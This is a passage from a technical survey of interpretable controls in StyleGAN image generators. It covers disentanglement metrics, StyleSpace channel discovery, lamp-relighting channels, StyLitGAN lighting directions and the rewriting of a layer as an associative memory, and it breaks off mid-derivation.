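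To calculate the first two scores, one trains a model to predict each attribute and records how much it relies on each coordinate. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of coordinate $i$ for attribute $j$, scaled so that the importances for each attribute add up to 1. With $K$ attributes and $L$ coordinates, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the formulas as

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}$$

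where $P_{ij}$ is $R_{ij}$ divided by the total importance of coordinate $i$. Each score is 1 if all the importance is in one place and 0 if it is spread evenly. The overall disentanglement score gives more weight to important coordinates, so unused ones don't affect it.

Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and scored them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were common enough, and for each one used only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring faces, 2% each. They compared W+ and S on a separate set of faces.

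| Space | Dimensions | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| W+ (second set) | 9,216 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| S (second set) | 9,088 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

These scores help show whether individual axes correspond to single factors, which linear decoding couldn't. Mixing the coordinates lowers disentanglement and completeness even though it loses no information. Eastwood and colleagues give the example of a linear mixture that has a disentanglement of 0, although a linear model recovers every factor from it perfectly. S scores higher than W, which suggests that style channels carry the same information as the coordinates of W but correspond more closely to single factors.

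A score of 0.75 is still some way below 1, the score for one attribute per channel. If a coordinate mattered equally for $n$ of the 31 attributes, it would score $1 - \log_{31} n$, so 0.54 corresponds to about five attributes and 0.75 to between two and three. Some of this overlap arises because attributes are correlated in faces. Grey hair is more common in old people, so a channel that controls only grey hair also helps to predict age. Eastwood and Williams designed the scores for data whose underlying factors are known, but the scores here use correlated classifier outputs instead.

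The completeness formula also gives higher scores to larger spaces, because the base of its logarithm is the number of coordinates. An attribute that depends equally on ten coordinates scores 0.63 in a space of 512 dimensions and 0.75 in one of 9,088. This explains only part of the difference between W and S, because their scores correspond to roughly 15 coordinates per attribute in W but only about three style channels in S.

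The result for W+ is less certain. To sample this space, Wu and colleagues gave each of the 18 layers a different random code, which produced less natural faces and left only 25 usable attributes. Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues tried the same with StyleGAN3 in *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022), but left W+ out of their comparison because the classifiers were unreliable on such unnatural images. For the other spaces, they found the same order as in StyleGAN2. Disentanglement was 0.37 for Z, 0.47 for W and 0.89 for S in a StyleGAN3 trained on aligned faces, and 0.45 for W and 0.79 for S in one trained on unaligned faces. S also scored highest in π-GAN, a generator of 3D faces, according to *LatentSwap3D* (2022).

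### Why a W+ coordinate affects a whole layer

Each layer computes its scaling factors from its code with an affine map, $s = Aw + b$. Adding an amount $\delta$ to coordinate $m$ of the code changes every factor in the layer:

$$\Delta s_i = A_{im}\,\delta \quad \text{for every channel } i$$

At a 32×32 layer, one W+ coordinate therefore changes 512 factors, unless some entries of $A$ are zero. Wu and colleagues think this is why single coordinates of W and W+ usually change several attributes.

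A style channel is one of those 512 factors, and it scales one channel of the feature map that enters the convolution. StyleGAN2 then rescales the convolution's weights to a fixed overall size, so strengthening one incoming channel slightly weakens the others.

Like any style, a style channel applies equally at every position in the image. A channel that changes only the mouth therefore depends on a unit in the previous layer that is active mainly around the mouth, much like the object units that Bau and colleagues found in progressive GANs.

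### Finding channels that act on one region

To find local style channels, Wu and colleagues computed a gradient map for each channel on a 32×32 grid, showing how strongly each part of the picture would respond to a tiny change in that channel. They then compared the maps with regions labelled by a segmentation network.

For a picture with style code $s$, let $M_c^s$ be the region of class $c$, such as hair, and $G_u^s$ the gradient map of channel $u$. The overlap score is

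$$OC_{u,c}^s = \frac{\big|(G_u^s > t_{u,c}^s) \cap M_c^s\big|}{|M_c^s|^d}$$

The threshold $t$ selects as many grid cells as the region contains. If hair covers 250 cells, the method takes the 250 cells that respond most strongly and counts how many are hair. With $d = 1$, the score would be the fraction that match. Wu and colleagues set $d = 2$ to give small regions more weight, since a close match with a small region shows more precise localisation.

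This weighting strongly favors small regions. A perfect match with 250 cells of hair scores 250/250² = 0.004, while matching two of 20 mouth cells scores 2/20² = 0.005. A typical hair channel still gets the label "hair" because its 20 most responsive cells are all in the hair. But a channel that affects the hair and, to a lesser extent, the mouth could get the wrong label.

They repeated this for 1,000 pictures and recorded which region scored highest for each channel. A channel counts as locally active if the same region scores highest in most pictures and the second most frequent top-scoring region does so at most half as often. The rule depends only on where the response is strongest, so a locally active channel can still have weak effects elsewhere.

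| Generator | Locally active channels | Channels tested | Share | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,871 | 6,048 | 30.9% | Clothes (34.9%), hair (21%) |
| Cars | 913 | 5,952 | 15.3% | Windows (33.1%), wheels (27.3%) |
| Bedrooms | 421 | 5,376 | 7.8% | Bed (27.6%) |

Most of these channels are in several middle layers, with very few in early or late ones. None of the 3,040 colour-output channels in the face generator was local. When Wu and colleagues disturbed the colour-output channels, the early ones mainly recoloured the centre of the main object, the middle ones recoloured all of it, and the late ones recoloured the whole image.

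Channels that act on the same region often control different attributes. For example, separate channels change whether an ear is visible, its shape, and whether it has an earring. Separate channels also change two properties of a bed or a car independently.

### How many of the channels are meaningful

A channel can act consistently on the hair without changing anything that has a name. Wu and colleagues looked at the 20 most local channels in each of nine regions of the face and decided for themselves which made a meaningful change:

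| Region | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| Eyes | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Nose | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Ears | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Mouth | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Hair | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Neck | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Clothes | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Background | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Across all nine regions, Wu and colleagues accepted 82% of the top five channels, 69% of the top ten and 57% of the top 20. The share falls as the channels become less local, so it would probably be lower among all 1,871. The face generator therefore has far fewer usable controls than locally active channels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement is subjective and that several accepted channels may control nearly the same thing, such as the size of the lips. Independent raters would have made these figures more convincing.

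### Why bedrooms have fewer local channels

The share of channels that are local is four times as high in the face generator as in the bedroom generator, possibly because the bedroom generator handles more varied scenes and separates them less well. But the test is also harder to pass for bedrooms.

Nearly every face picture shows eyes, a nose and a mouth in about the same place, but bedrooms vary in their furniture and viewpoint. If windows were visible in only 40% of bedroom pictures, the test would reject a channel that controls only windows, because windows couldn't be the highest-scoring region in most pictures. Counting only the pictures in which windows are visible would solve this.

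The segmentation network could also contribute, since it must distinguish many kinds of furniture in pictures only 128 pixels wide. The test also leaves out any channel that changes the light or colour of the whole room. The 7.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of bedroom channels that control a single property.

### Finding a channel from 10 to 30 examples

The gradient method finds channels for a region, but someone who wants to make hair grey needs the right channel among hundreds that affect hair. Wu and colleagues find it from a few pictures that show the attribute. For each example, they calculate how far every style channel is from its average over all generated faces, in standard deviations:

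$$\delta^e = \frac{s^e - \mu^p}{\sigma^p}$$

Here $s^e$ is the style code of the example, and $\mu^p$ and $\sigma^p$ are the mean and standard deviation over all faces. They then rank each channel $u$ by its relevance ratio,

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u^e|}{\sigma_u^e}$$

where the numerator is the size of the channel's average distance over the examples, and the denominator shows how much that distance varies between them (its standard deviation). A high ratio means that the examples all differ from the average face in the same direction and by a similar amount.

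Suppose a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over all faces, and its values in three grey-haired faces are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Their distances from the mean are 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 standard deviations. The average of these distances is 2.0 and their standard deviation is 0.4, a ratio of 5. In another channel, the same faces might have distances of −1, 3 and 4. These also average 2.0, but their standard deviation is about 2.6, so the ratio is only 0.8.

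The method needs few examples because it compares them with the whole population, one channel at a time. InterFaceGAN needs thousands of faces with the attribute and thousands without it, and the second group is harder to choose well. For blond hair, for instance, it should include every other hair colour.

Wu and colleagues drew 10, 20 or 30 examples of sideburns, smiles or grey hair and checked whether the five highest-ranked channels included one already known to control the attribute. With 20 examples, the success rate exceeded 92% when they considered only channels that act on the relevant region. This restriction helps because some of the 6,048 channels will look consistent in a small sample by chance.

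A channel can have a high ratio without controlling the attribute. If most grey-haired examples are also wrinkled, channels for wrinkles will rank highly for grey hair too. A researcher still has to change the channel and look at the result.

### Which attributes have their own channel

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 26 facial attributes with 1,000 examples each and checked the 30 highest-ranked channels by hand. They found at least one channel that controlled the attribute separately for 16 of them. For 14 of the 16, the top-ranked channel was one of these. Some of the channels they list are:

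| Attribute | Channels found | Grid of the convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 4 | 8×8 |
| Bangs | 8 | 8×8 to 32×32 |
| Smile | 1 | 16×16 |
| Gender | 1 | 32×32 |
| Grey hair | 1 | 64×64 |
| Black hair | 1 | 64×64 |
| Lipstick | 1 | 128×128 |

The grids are in line with the layer-wise edits, in which glasses and smiles responded to early layers and colours to later ones.

The number of channels for an attribute depends partly on how people name things. Black hair and blond hair share their top-ranked channel, which seems to make hair lighter or darker. Three of the four channels for a receding hairline are also channels for bangs. Wu and colleagues report that each channel for bangs produces a different hairstyle, so the word "bangs" covers several properties that the generator controls separately.

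Wu and colleagues found no separate control for the other ten attributes: young, chubby, high cheekbones, bags under the eyes, big nose, big lips, brown hair, straight hair, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows. "Young" may lack its own channel because the generator has separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, all related to age, so making a face look younger requires changing several of them. The researchers also note that high cheekbones tend to occur with smiling, and big lips with certain skin colours.

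However, the example-based method missed at least two channels that the gradient method found, one for arched eyebrows and one for bushy eyebrows. The generator therefore has single-channel controls for at least 18 of the 26 attributes. Other controls may rank below the top 30.

### Measuring side effects

The 16 successes also rest on visual inspection. For a more objective test, Wu and colleagues introduced attribute dependency, which measures how much an edit changes attributes that it should leave alone. They move a target attribute $t$ by a set amount and record the change $\Delta l_i$ in the classifier's score for every other attribute $i$:

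$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

There are $k$ other attributes, and $\sigma(l_i)$ is the standard deviation of each attribute's score. If an edit for grey hair shifts three other attributes by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, its mean dependency is 0.2. A second version, max-AD, takes the largest change instead, which here is 0.3. Lower values mean the edit changes other attributes less.

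To compare the methods fairly, Wu and colleagues adjusted the strength of every edit on 3,000 faces until the target's score had moved by the same amount: 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 standard deviation. As a control, they changed only StyleGAN2's noise inputs, which shows how much the scores fluctuate when the face stays practically the same. They used changes in the scores because the absolute values are unreliable; for example, their lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man.

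For edits to gender, grey hair and lipstick, single style channels had lower mean attribute dependency, a measure of how much an edit changes other attributes, than GANSpace and InterFaceGAN at every edit strength. Their maximum attribute dependency was also lower, and they changed the person's identity less, as measured by a face-recognition network. In the example pictures, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, and GANSpace's lipstick edit changed the brightness of the face.

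This is good evidence for attributes that have their own channel, as all three of these do. It doesn't show that style channels would be better for "young", which takes several channels to edit. The InterFaceGAN edits also changed the code at all layers. Shen and colleagues had found that limiting an edit to suitable layers reduces side effects, so a layer-limited version would have been a stronger baseline.

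### Reconstructing a photograph or editing it

Wu and colleagues reconstructed photographs most closely by searching in S, but these reconstructions were also the hardest to edit naturally. This is probably because a search in S can reproduce an unusual detail by combining settings that never occurred together in training. The picture may then look right, but changing one style channel can have unexpected effects.

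In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) tested edits on a generated car whose original code in W they knew. They then searched the extended space, where each layer can have any code, and found a code that produced a nearly identical picture. The same edits looked good when applied to the original code but warped the car when applied to the new one. The problem therefore lies in the new code, since the generator could produce the picture normally.

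Tov and colleagues call this the distortion–editability tradeoff. They trained an encoder to output one code plus an offset for each layer, keeping the offsets small and the codes similar to those from the mapping network. This improved edits but made reconstructions slightly less accurate. Wu and colleagues compromised differently for S, using an encoder to supply a starting point and then refining it with a search of 50 steps instead of a few thousand. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) keeps a code in W, which is easy to edit, and adjusts the generator so that this code reproduces the photograph accurately.

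*LatRef-Diff* (2026) still lists this trade-off as the first challenge for face editing with GANs. In *Weak Segmentation-Guided GAN for realistic color edition* (2026), Auriau, Malherbe and Perrot compared their hair-colouring network with a simple StyleSpace method on real photographs. The StyleSpace method missed the requested colour by 17.2 units on a perceptual scale, compared with 5.0 for their network and 25.2 for the unedited photographs. It also changed the background about ten times as much as their network did and altered people's faces, which the paper attributes to imperfect inversion. The background figure includes errors present before any edit, so it is weak evidence about the hair-colour channels themselves.

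Another option is to store part of the picture as a feature map. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) does this with StyleGAN2 to show how a healthy person's medical image would look if that person were a patient. It uses feature maps because they preserve more detail than W.

### Testing classifiers with style channels

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, use single style channels to find out what an image classifier responds to. They chose S, the space of these channels, because of its disentanglement score of 0.75. Their program, Detect, starts from random codes, so it doesn't need inversion, which is the search for a code that reproduces an existing image.

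To test a classifier that recognises glasses, Detect generates a face and calculates which style channels would affect the classifier's score most. It changes these channels one at a time and keeps those that lower the score by at least 40%. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then compares the faces before and after each change and checks whether the glasses are different. If they aren't, the classifier has responded to something irrelevant.

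Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers that detected glasses with over 99% accuracy. Of the channels that influenced the ResNet50, a convolutional network, 65% changed the glasses. Of those that influenced the vision transformer, whose main layers stayed fixed during training on this task, 41% did. The ResNet50 also responded to eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer also responded to face width and lighting. Most of the relevant channels were in the 4×4 to 16×16 layers, which include the 8×8 layers where Wu and colleagues found their glasses channels.

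They then retrained the last layer of the ResNet50 on both original photographs and generated faces. Its accuracy on generated faces it had not seen rose from 93.5% to 100%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 99.7%.

The method assumes that each channel changes only one thing, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. If a channel clearly changes the glasses and slightly changes the eyebrows, they count it as a glasses channel. The opposite case is harder to detect, because a channel that mainly moves the eyebrows could also make the frames a little thinner, and the classifier might be responding to the frames. Single channels were also less suitable for some tasks, such as testing a car detector, where an older method that blends whole codes in W produced test images closer to the point where the detector's output changes.

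### Monkeys, medical images and facial injections

The relevance ratio also works on macaques. Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025) trained a StyleGAN2 on macaque faces in *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*. They compared each expression with the same animals' neutral faces and looked for channels with high ratios in every open-mouthed expression. Changing the top five opened and closed the mouth, and changing another five opened and closed the eyes. Across 20 macaques, the averages of these channels separated open from closed mouths and eyes regardless of the animal.

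Some other recent systems use W+ codes instead of single style channels. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that a doctor would recognise and then bases its diagnosis on them. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built one on StyleGAN codes in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*. To show which parts of an image the model associates with a concept, they shift the code in that concept's direction and mark what changes. The model's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, averaged 63% across concepts for skin lesions and 39% for chest X-rays. Both scores equal the best of the other models they tested.

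A direction in W+ changes many style channels at once, so the marked area may include features that often accompany the concept but aren't part of it. Fang and colleagues reduce this risk by using steps of different sizes and keeping areas that change repeatedly, including at small steps. They judged the locations from example images, where their model marked smaller and more specific areas than the other models did.

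Arnaud, Daoudi and Guerreschi (2026), in *Localized Latent Editing for Dose-Response Modeling in Botulinum Toxin Injection Planning*, need edits that affect only one eyebrow, eye or corner of the mouth. They paste that part from a more symmetrical version of the patient's face into the photograph, invert the result, and use the difference between the two W+ codes as a direction. A second model predicts how far to move in each direction for a given dose. On nine new patients, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in asymmetry ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across six measurements. A model that predicted the measurements directly, without generating a face, had a higher correlation on four of them.

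## A style channel that brightens lamps

In *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) found that one style channel of a StyleGAN2 trained on bedrooms brightens the lamps specifically. Editing layers 6–11 can make a bedroom look more brightly lit, but it doesn't single out the lamps. Photographs of the same room with its lamps on and off are scarce, and the channel let the researchers generate any number of such pairs to train a second network.

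### Finding the channel from one picture

Cui and colleagues generated 12 bedrooms and chose one in which a lamp lights up part of a wall. They marked the bright part of the wall, not the lamp, because they wanted a channel that controls how light spreads through the room. They then set each of 5,120 style channels to zero in turn and added up how much the marked pixels changed:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{p} T_p\,\big|x_p - x'_{c,p}\big|$$

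Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'_c$ is the picture with channel $c$ set to zero, and $T_p$ is 1 if pixel $p$ is in the marked area and 0 otherwise. The channel with the highest score became the lighting channel.

The relevance ratio of Wu and colleagues needs 10 to 30 examples. Cui and colleagues needed only one because they changed every channel and measured the result directly. But their score counts any change in the marked area, so a channel that changes the wall's colour could rank as high as one that dims the lamp. The five highest-ranked channels controlled somewhat different things, including reflections, the size of the lampshade, the colour temperature and the angle of the light. Cui and colleagues judged the top-ranked one best for their purpose.

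They also used the same technique to find a separate channel for the light from windows. The paper's text does not give the layer or number of either channel, so it isn't clear whether the lamp channel is in the layers where Yang and colleagues could change indoor lighting.

### Brighter lamps and dark patches

Raising the lamp channel brightens lamps realistically. Setting it to a negative value often creates an unrealistic dark patch over the lamp instead of making it look switched off.

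This is probably because a style channel multiplies one incoming channel of a convolution. When the style value is zero, the incoming channel contributes nothing. When it is negative, the incoming channel contributes with the opposite sign, and StyleGAN2's rescaling of the weights doesn't undo this because it depends only on their squares. If the incoming channel normally adds a glow around lamps, a negative value subtracts one, which would explain the dark patch.

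The channel therefore seems to control the amount of lamplight, not whether a lamp is on. To act as a switch, it would need an "off" setting at which the generator draws the lampshade lit only by the rest of the room. Zero is more likely to be that setting than a negative number, but Cui and colleagues don't describe what lamps typically look like at zero.

The channel also doesn't control everything that a real lamp would change. *turning off lights with model editing*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeats an account that David Bau, a co-author of the paper, gives in talks. In the post's pictures, the lamp dims but some of the light reflected off the wall remains. According to the post, the researchers also found about 20 other neurons that adjust subtler lighting effects. This account is second-hand, but it fits the published ranking, in which several channels affected the same patch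 of wall. Cui and colleagues chose the lamp channel for its effect on one wall, so its effect on reflected light may vary from picture to picture.

In *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026) also treated the two directions differently, training one add-on for a newer image-editing model to turn lights on and another to turn them off. They argue that a bright lamp can hide shadows and the colours of materials, so turning it off means restoring details that the photograph has lost. This can't fully explain the dark patches in StyleGAN2, which generates the room from a code and doesn't have to recover details from an overexposed photograph.

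Turning a light on can also be harder than turning it off. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026) found that every model tested could remove a highlight when turning a light off, but none reproduced the highlight's exact position and shape when turning the light on.

### Brightening one of two lamps

A style channel has one value for the whole grid, so two lamps in a bedroom brighten together. According to the forum post, the researchers found no neuron that controls only one of them. Cui and colleagues solved this by giving the style a different value at each position:

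$$S = S_m \circ M + S_0 \circ (1 - M)$$

$S_0$ contains the original style at every position, $S_m$ is the same except that the lamp channel is set to $m$, and $M$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1. If the channel's original value is 1 and $m$ is 5, its new value is 5 where $M$ is 1, 3 where $M$ is 0.5, and 1 where $M$ is 0.

To make the mask, a segmentation network finds the largest lamp in the picture. The mask is centred on this lamp, has a radius of 1.5 times the lamp's height or width (whichever is larger), and fades with distance. In Cui and colleagues' example, the masked edit brightens only the left lamp, whereas the same edit without a mask changes both.

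The mask alone selects the left lamp, so the experiment doesn't show that StyleGAN2 has a separate variable for each lamp. The mask also limits where the lamp's light can fall, because a patch of ceiling far outside the mask keeps its original style.

### Teaching a second network to relight photographs

Using the channel on a photograph normally requires inverting the photograph first, but Cui and colleagues found that inversion reproduces complicated rooms poorly. So they used StyleGAN2 only to produce training data for a second network. Each random code gives two pictures, one with its usual lighting and one with the lamp channel set to a random positive value $m$. The second network, based on the image-to-image translator pix2pixHD, learns to turn the first picture into the second. It receives $m$ as an extra input, so a user can choose how bright to make the lamps.

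Cui and colleagues avoided the dark patches by reversing half of the pairs, so that the second network receives the brightened picture with $-m$ and has to produce the original. It therefore learns to dim lamps without training on pictures made with negative settings. When they trained it on such pictures instead, it put darker blotches over the lamps and left some reflected light on the ceiling. The second network can thus dim lamps more realistically than the channel that supplied its training data.

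The Lonoff ("Lights on/off") test set has 306 precisely aligned images from nine types of indoor space, photographed from a tripod with different combinations of lights switched on. A room with three separately switched lamps has seven images, one for every combination except all off.

The test was to turn on every visible light. Each of 206 pairs consists of a photograph with some lights off and one of the same room with all of them on. Every method produced three versions of increasing brightness, and only the best one counted. The test did not include turning lights off, because a room without any light would be completely black. *Local Relighting of Real Scenes* gives these results, where lower is better in every column:

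| Method | LPIPS | Mean squared error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network | 0.205 | 0.084 | 1.842 |
| Second network without $m$ as an input | 0.207 | 0.103 | 1.982 |
| Inversion with an encoder (e4e) | 0.498 | 0.115 | 25.79 |
| Inversion by search (StyleGAN-ADA) | 0.471 | 0.153 | 19.73 |

The LPIPS and error columns come from Lonoff. FID comes from a separate test on LSUN bedrooms, which compares 50,000 relit photographs with 50,000 ordinary ones. The test used only 2,500 relit photographs for the slow search method.

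These numbers measure the second network and are only indirect evidence about the lamp channel. Both inversion methods also raised a StyleGAN lighting channel, but they scored poorly mostly because their reconstructions were heavily distorted and often lost the lamps. A network can also get a low FID by changing very little, and one that returned every bedroom photograph unaltered would score almost perfectly. Preserving the room also improves the LPIPS score. The comparison doesn't include scores for the unedited Lonoff photographs, which would have shown how much of the 0.205 comes from better lighting.

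Still, the second network learned what usually differs between the two pictures in a pair. If the channel had regularly changed the bed or the curtains, the network would probably have learned to change them too. It mostly left the rest of the room unchanged, which suggests that the channel mainly affects light.

The second network also works on some light sources that are rare in bedrooms, such as fires, traffic lights and road signs. But it missed a large lamp that looked unlike the ones StyleGAN2 generates, until a user marked it. In another photograph, it turned off a flashlight but left the flashlight's beam on the table. In a third, it treated a cat as a light source. When a user deliberately masked the cat, the version of the network that accepts masks made the cat glow.

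### Relighting a whole room with StyLitGAN

Someone who wants evening light or sun through a window needs to change much more than the lamps. Bhattad, Soole and Forsyth (2024), in *StyLitGAN*, searched for directions in W+ that change a room's lighting while keeping its surfaces and layout the same. They started from a separate network that splits a picture $I$ into three parts:

$$I = A \times S + G$$

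$A$ is albedo, the share of light each surface reflects, which gives the surface its own colour. $S$ is shading, which depends on how much light reaches the surface, and $G$ is gloss, such as the shine on a polished table. A white wall in shadow and a grey wall in bright light can have the same pixel values, but the white wall has a higher albedo.

The search starts with 16 random directions and adjusts them over 2,000 generated pictures. It adds each direction $d_i$ to a picture's code, generates the new picture and applies several penalties:

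- A consistency loss penalises changes in albedo.
- A diversity loss penalises directions that produce similar shading and gloss. It equals $-\log\det N$, where $N_{ij} = t_i^{\top}t_j$ and $t_i$ is a coarse summary of the shading and gloss under direction $i$. If two summaries are identical, the determinant is 0 and the loss is infinite.
- A distinction loss trains a classifier to recognise which direction was used, which discourages changes too small to see.
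- A saturation loss penalises large areas that are too bright or too dark.

The supplement to *StyLitGAN* shows that without the consistency loss, the search changed surface colours considerably, and without the diversity loss, it produced pictures that were the same as the originals.

Bhattad and colleagues repeated the search with 25 combinations of settings and decomposition networks. They pooled the 160 directions from the ten best combinations and discarded those that hardly changed the picture or changed its brightness uniformly, which left 108. They then selected 16 of these one at a time, preferring directions that added variety without altering albedo much.

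The same 16 directions work on all other pictures from that generator. The first two tend to switch on bedside lamps, one with an orange tinge and the other with weaker white light. The third adds strong light from the window. In an earlier version, *Enriching StyleGAN with Illumination Physics* (Bhattad and Forsyth, 2022), the directions had no obvious meaning shared across rooms, so the later selection step may have helped.

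Each direction has the same shape as a W+ code, which is 14 × 512 = 7,168 numbers for a generator with 14 layers, and can therefore change every layer. Bhattad and Forsyth present this as an advantage over the method of Yang and colleagues, which requires a search for suitable layers to avoid changing the layout. StyLitGAN instead uses its losses to keep the layout stable.

### How well the room stays the same

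To measure changes in albedo, Bhattad and colleagues compared 8×8-pixel patches around 100 points before and after relighting. Their score is

$$d_a(p, q) = 1 - \max \cos(p', q')$$

where $p'$ and $q'$ are the two patches multiplied by brightness patterns that vary linearly across them, chosen to make the patches match as well as possible. If a patch of wallpaper merely becomes half as bright, the score is 0. If its pattern or colour changes, no adjustment of brightness can make the patches match exactly.

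By this measure, StyLitGAN changed surfaces less than the indoor-lighting edit of Yang and colleagues. GAN-control, a method developed for faces, often changed the whole layout of a bedroom. The comparison favoured StyLitGAN because its directions were selected partly by the same score. The score also assumes that light changes in strength but not colour, so orange lamplight could count as a change in albedo. Videos of the edits show small local changes in the shapes of objects.

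FID rose from 5.01 to 14.23 for bedrooms and from 5.02 to 37.87 for faces. Bhattad and colleagues expected an increase because they wanted lighting that is rare in the training photographs, and they judged realism by eye. But visual flaws would also raise FID, so the score can't confirm that the pictures are realistic. *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) uses StyLitGAN's rooms to train a relighting network but evaluates the results only by example, on the grounds that numerical scores on generated pictures would have doubtful value.

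In StyLitGAN's supplement, its directions gave plausible results on one inverted photograph. However, Xing, Groh and colleagues (2024) report in *LumiNet* that the method does not transfer well to real images. Like Cui and colleagues, they instead used the GAN to generate training data. They encoded bedroom photographs, generated seven lightings of each, and kept about 1,000 scenes. They then trained a diffusion model on these scenes and real photographs to copy the lighting of one room to another.

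### One channel or thousands of coordinates

The lamp channel and StyLitGAN's second direction can both brighten a bedside lamp. Reversing the lamp channel often produces a dark patch. In Bhattad and colleagues' example, reversing the second direction produces a well-lit room with the lamp off, while applying it forward produces a room with the lamp on and little light from outside. The second direction therefore gives a more believable unlit lamp, but it also changes the daylight.

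This difference would make sense if a realistic lighting change requires many channels to change together, as the other lighting channels in Cui and colleagues' ranking also suggest. But StyLitGAN doesn't establish how many channels are necessary. None of its losses favors directions that change few coordinates, so the search could spread a change over thousands of them even if a handful would be enough.

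To test how much the second StyLitGAN direction depends on the lamp channel, a researcher could find that channel in the same generator, hold it at its original value while applying the direction, and see whether the bedside lamps still come on.

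## The link between windows and reflections, and how it was reversed

Brightening a lamp in a generated bedroom also brightens the wall beside it, so the generator must connect light sources with the surfaces they light. Researchers studied one such connection in a progressive GAN trained on kitchens, where adding a window to a wall also adds reflections to shiny tabletops. They reversed the connection by changing the weights of a single layer, so that adding a window made the reflections fainter.

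### Windows that add reflections

The link between windows and reflections appeared in a photo-editing tool, a version of GANPaint first presented in 2019. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*. The tool reproduces a photograph with a progressive GAN, switches on the window units after layer 4 where the user paints, and slightly adjusts the later layers to keep the rest of the picture close to the photograph.

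Bau's 2020 slides, *Rewriting Generative Networks*, show a window painted into a photograph of a kitchen. Under the heading "Non-local editing effects", Bau points out the window, reflections and some distortions.

If the edit doesn't change the features at the table's grid positions, later layers must carry the effect from the wall to the table. Each 3×3 convolution passes a signal one grid position further, which is 16 pixels at layers 5 and 6, 8 pixels at layers 7 and 8, and half as far again with each later pair of layers. Over layers 5 to 14 this adds up to 62 pixels in a picture 256 pixels wide. A window added at layer 4 can therefore affect a table up to about a quarter of the picture's width away, but not one on the far side of the room.

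*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the link as a rule that approximates how light travels through a scene. The rule may be cruder than that, because if kitchens with bright windows usually have bright tabletops in the training photographs, a generator could reproduce the association without representing the direction of the light. Moving a window along the wall and checking whether the reflection moves as it would on a real table could test this, but the published examples only compare kitchens with and without windows.

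### A layer as a memory

The rewriting work was meant to change a rule for every picture a generator makes. In a blog post about it, Bau (2020) compares editing one image to changing a field in a database record, and rewriting to changing the program's logic.

Bau and colleagues changed only one layer of the generator, and compared that layer's output, rather than finished pictures, with a target. They chose this method over fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights until the generator reproduces a few edited examples while its other pictures stay the same, because they found that fine-tuning generalises badly. A generator has enough adjustable weights to copy the look of the examples without applying the change elsewhere.

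Their method treats the layer as a memory. Take a 3×3 convolution that turns 512 channels into 256. Seen from the input side, each grid position adds a small pattern to the 3×3 positions around it in the output, and the layer sums the overlapping patterns. The 512 numbers at the input position are the key, $k$. The pattern has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 numbers and is the value, $v$. If the weights are arranged as a matrix $W$ with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, then

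$$v = Wk$$

This is another description of the same computation. A key might stand for "the top of a tower", and its value would be the features that produce a pointed roof there.

In a StyleGAN2 church model, one key tends to match similar places in different pictures. Bau and colleagues also kept the features in a small patch, set the rest of the feature map to zero, and ran the remaining layers, which usually produced the same object as in the full picture. They measured this with the FID between isolated patches and crops of the same size from complete pictures. From the scores, they judged feature maps 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and those from layer 4 onwards in the progressive GAN suitable for this kind of editing. In earlier layers, the output from a patch depends too much on the features around it.

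### Deriving the update

The idea of using a matrix as a memory dates from the 1970s. If all the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$ returns every value exactly, because multiplying it by one key cancels all the other terms. But a layer with 512 input channels has room for only 512 perpendicular keys. For keys that overlap, the best matrix is the one with the smallest total squared error. With the keys as the columns of $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, it is

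$$W_0 = \arg\min_W \lVert V - WK \rVert^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W_0 KK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

Now suppose that a user wants the key $k_*$ to return a new value $v_*$. The new matrix $W_1$ should still minimise the error on the old pairs, but it must also satisfy $W_1 k_* = v_*$ exactly. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add a multiplier for each output number. Collected in a vector $\Lambda$, the multipliers give

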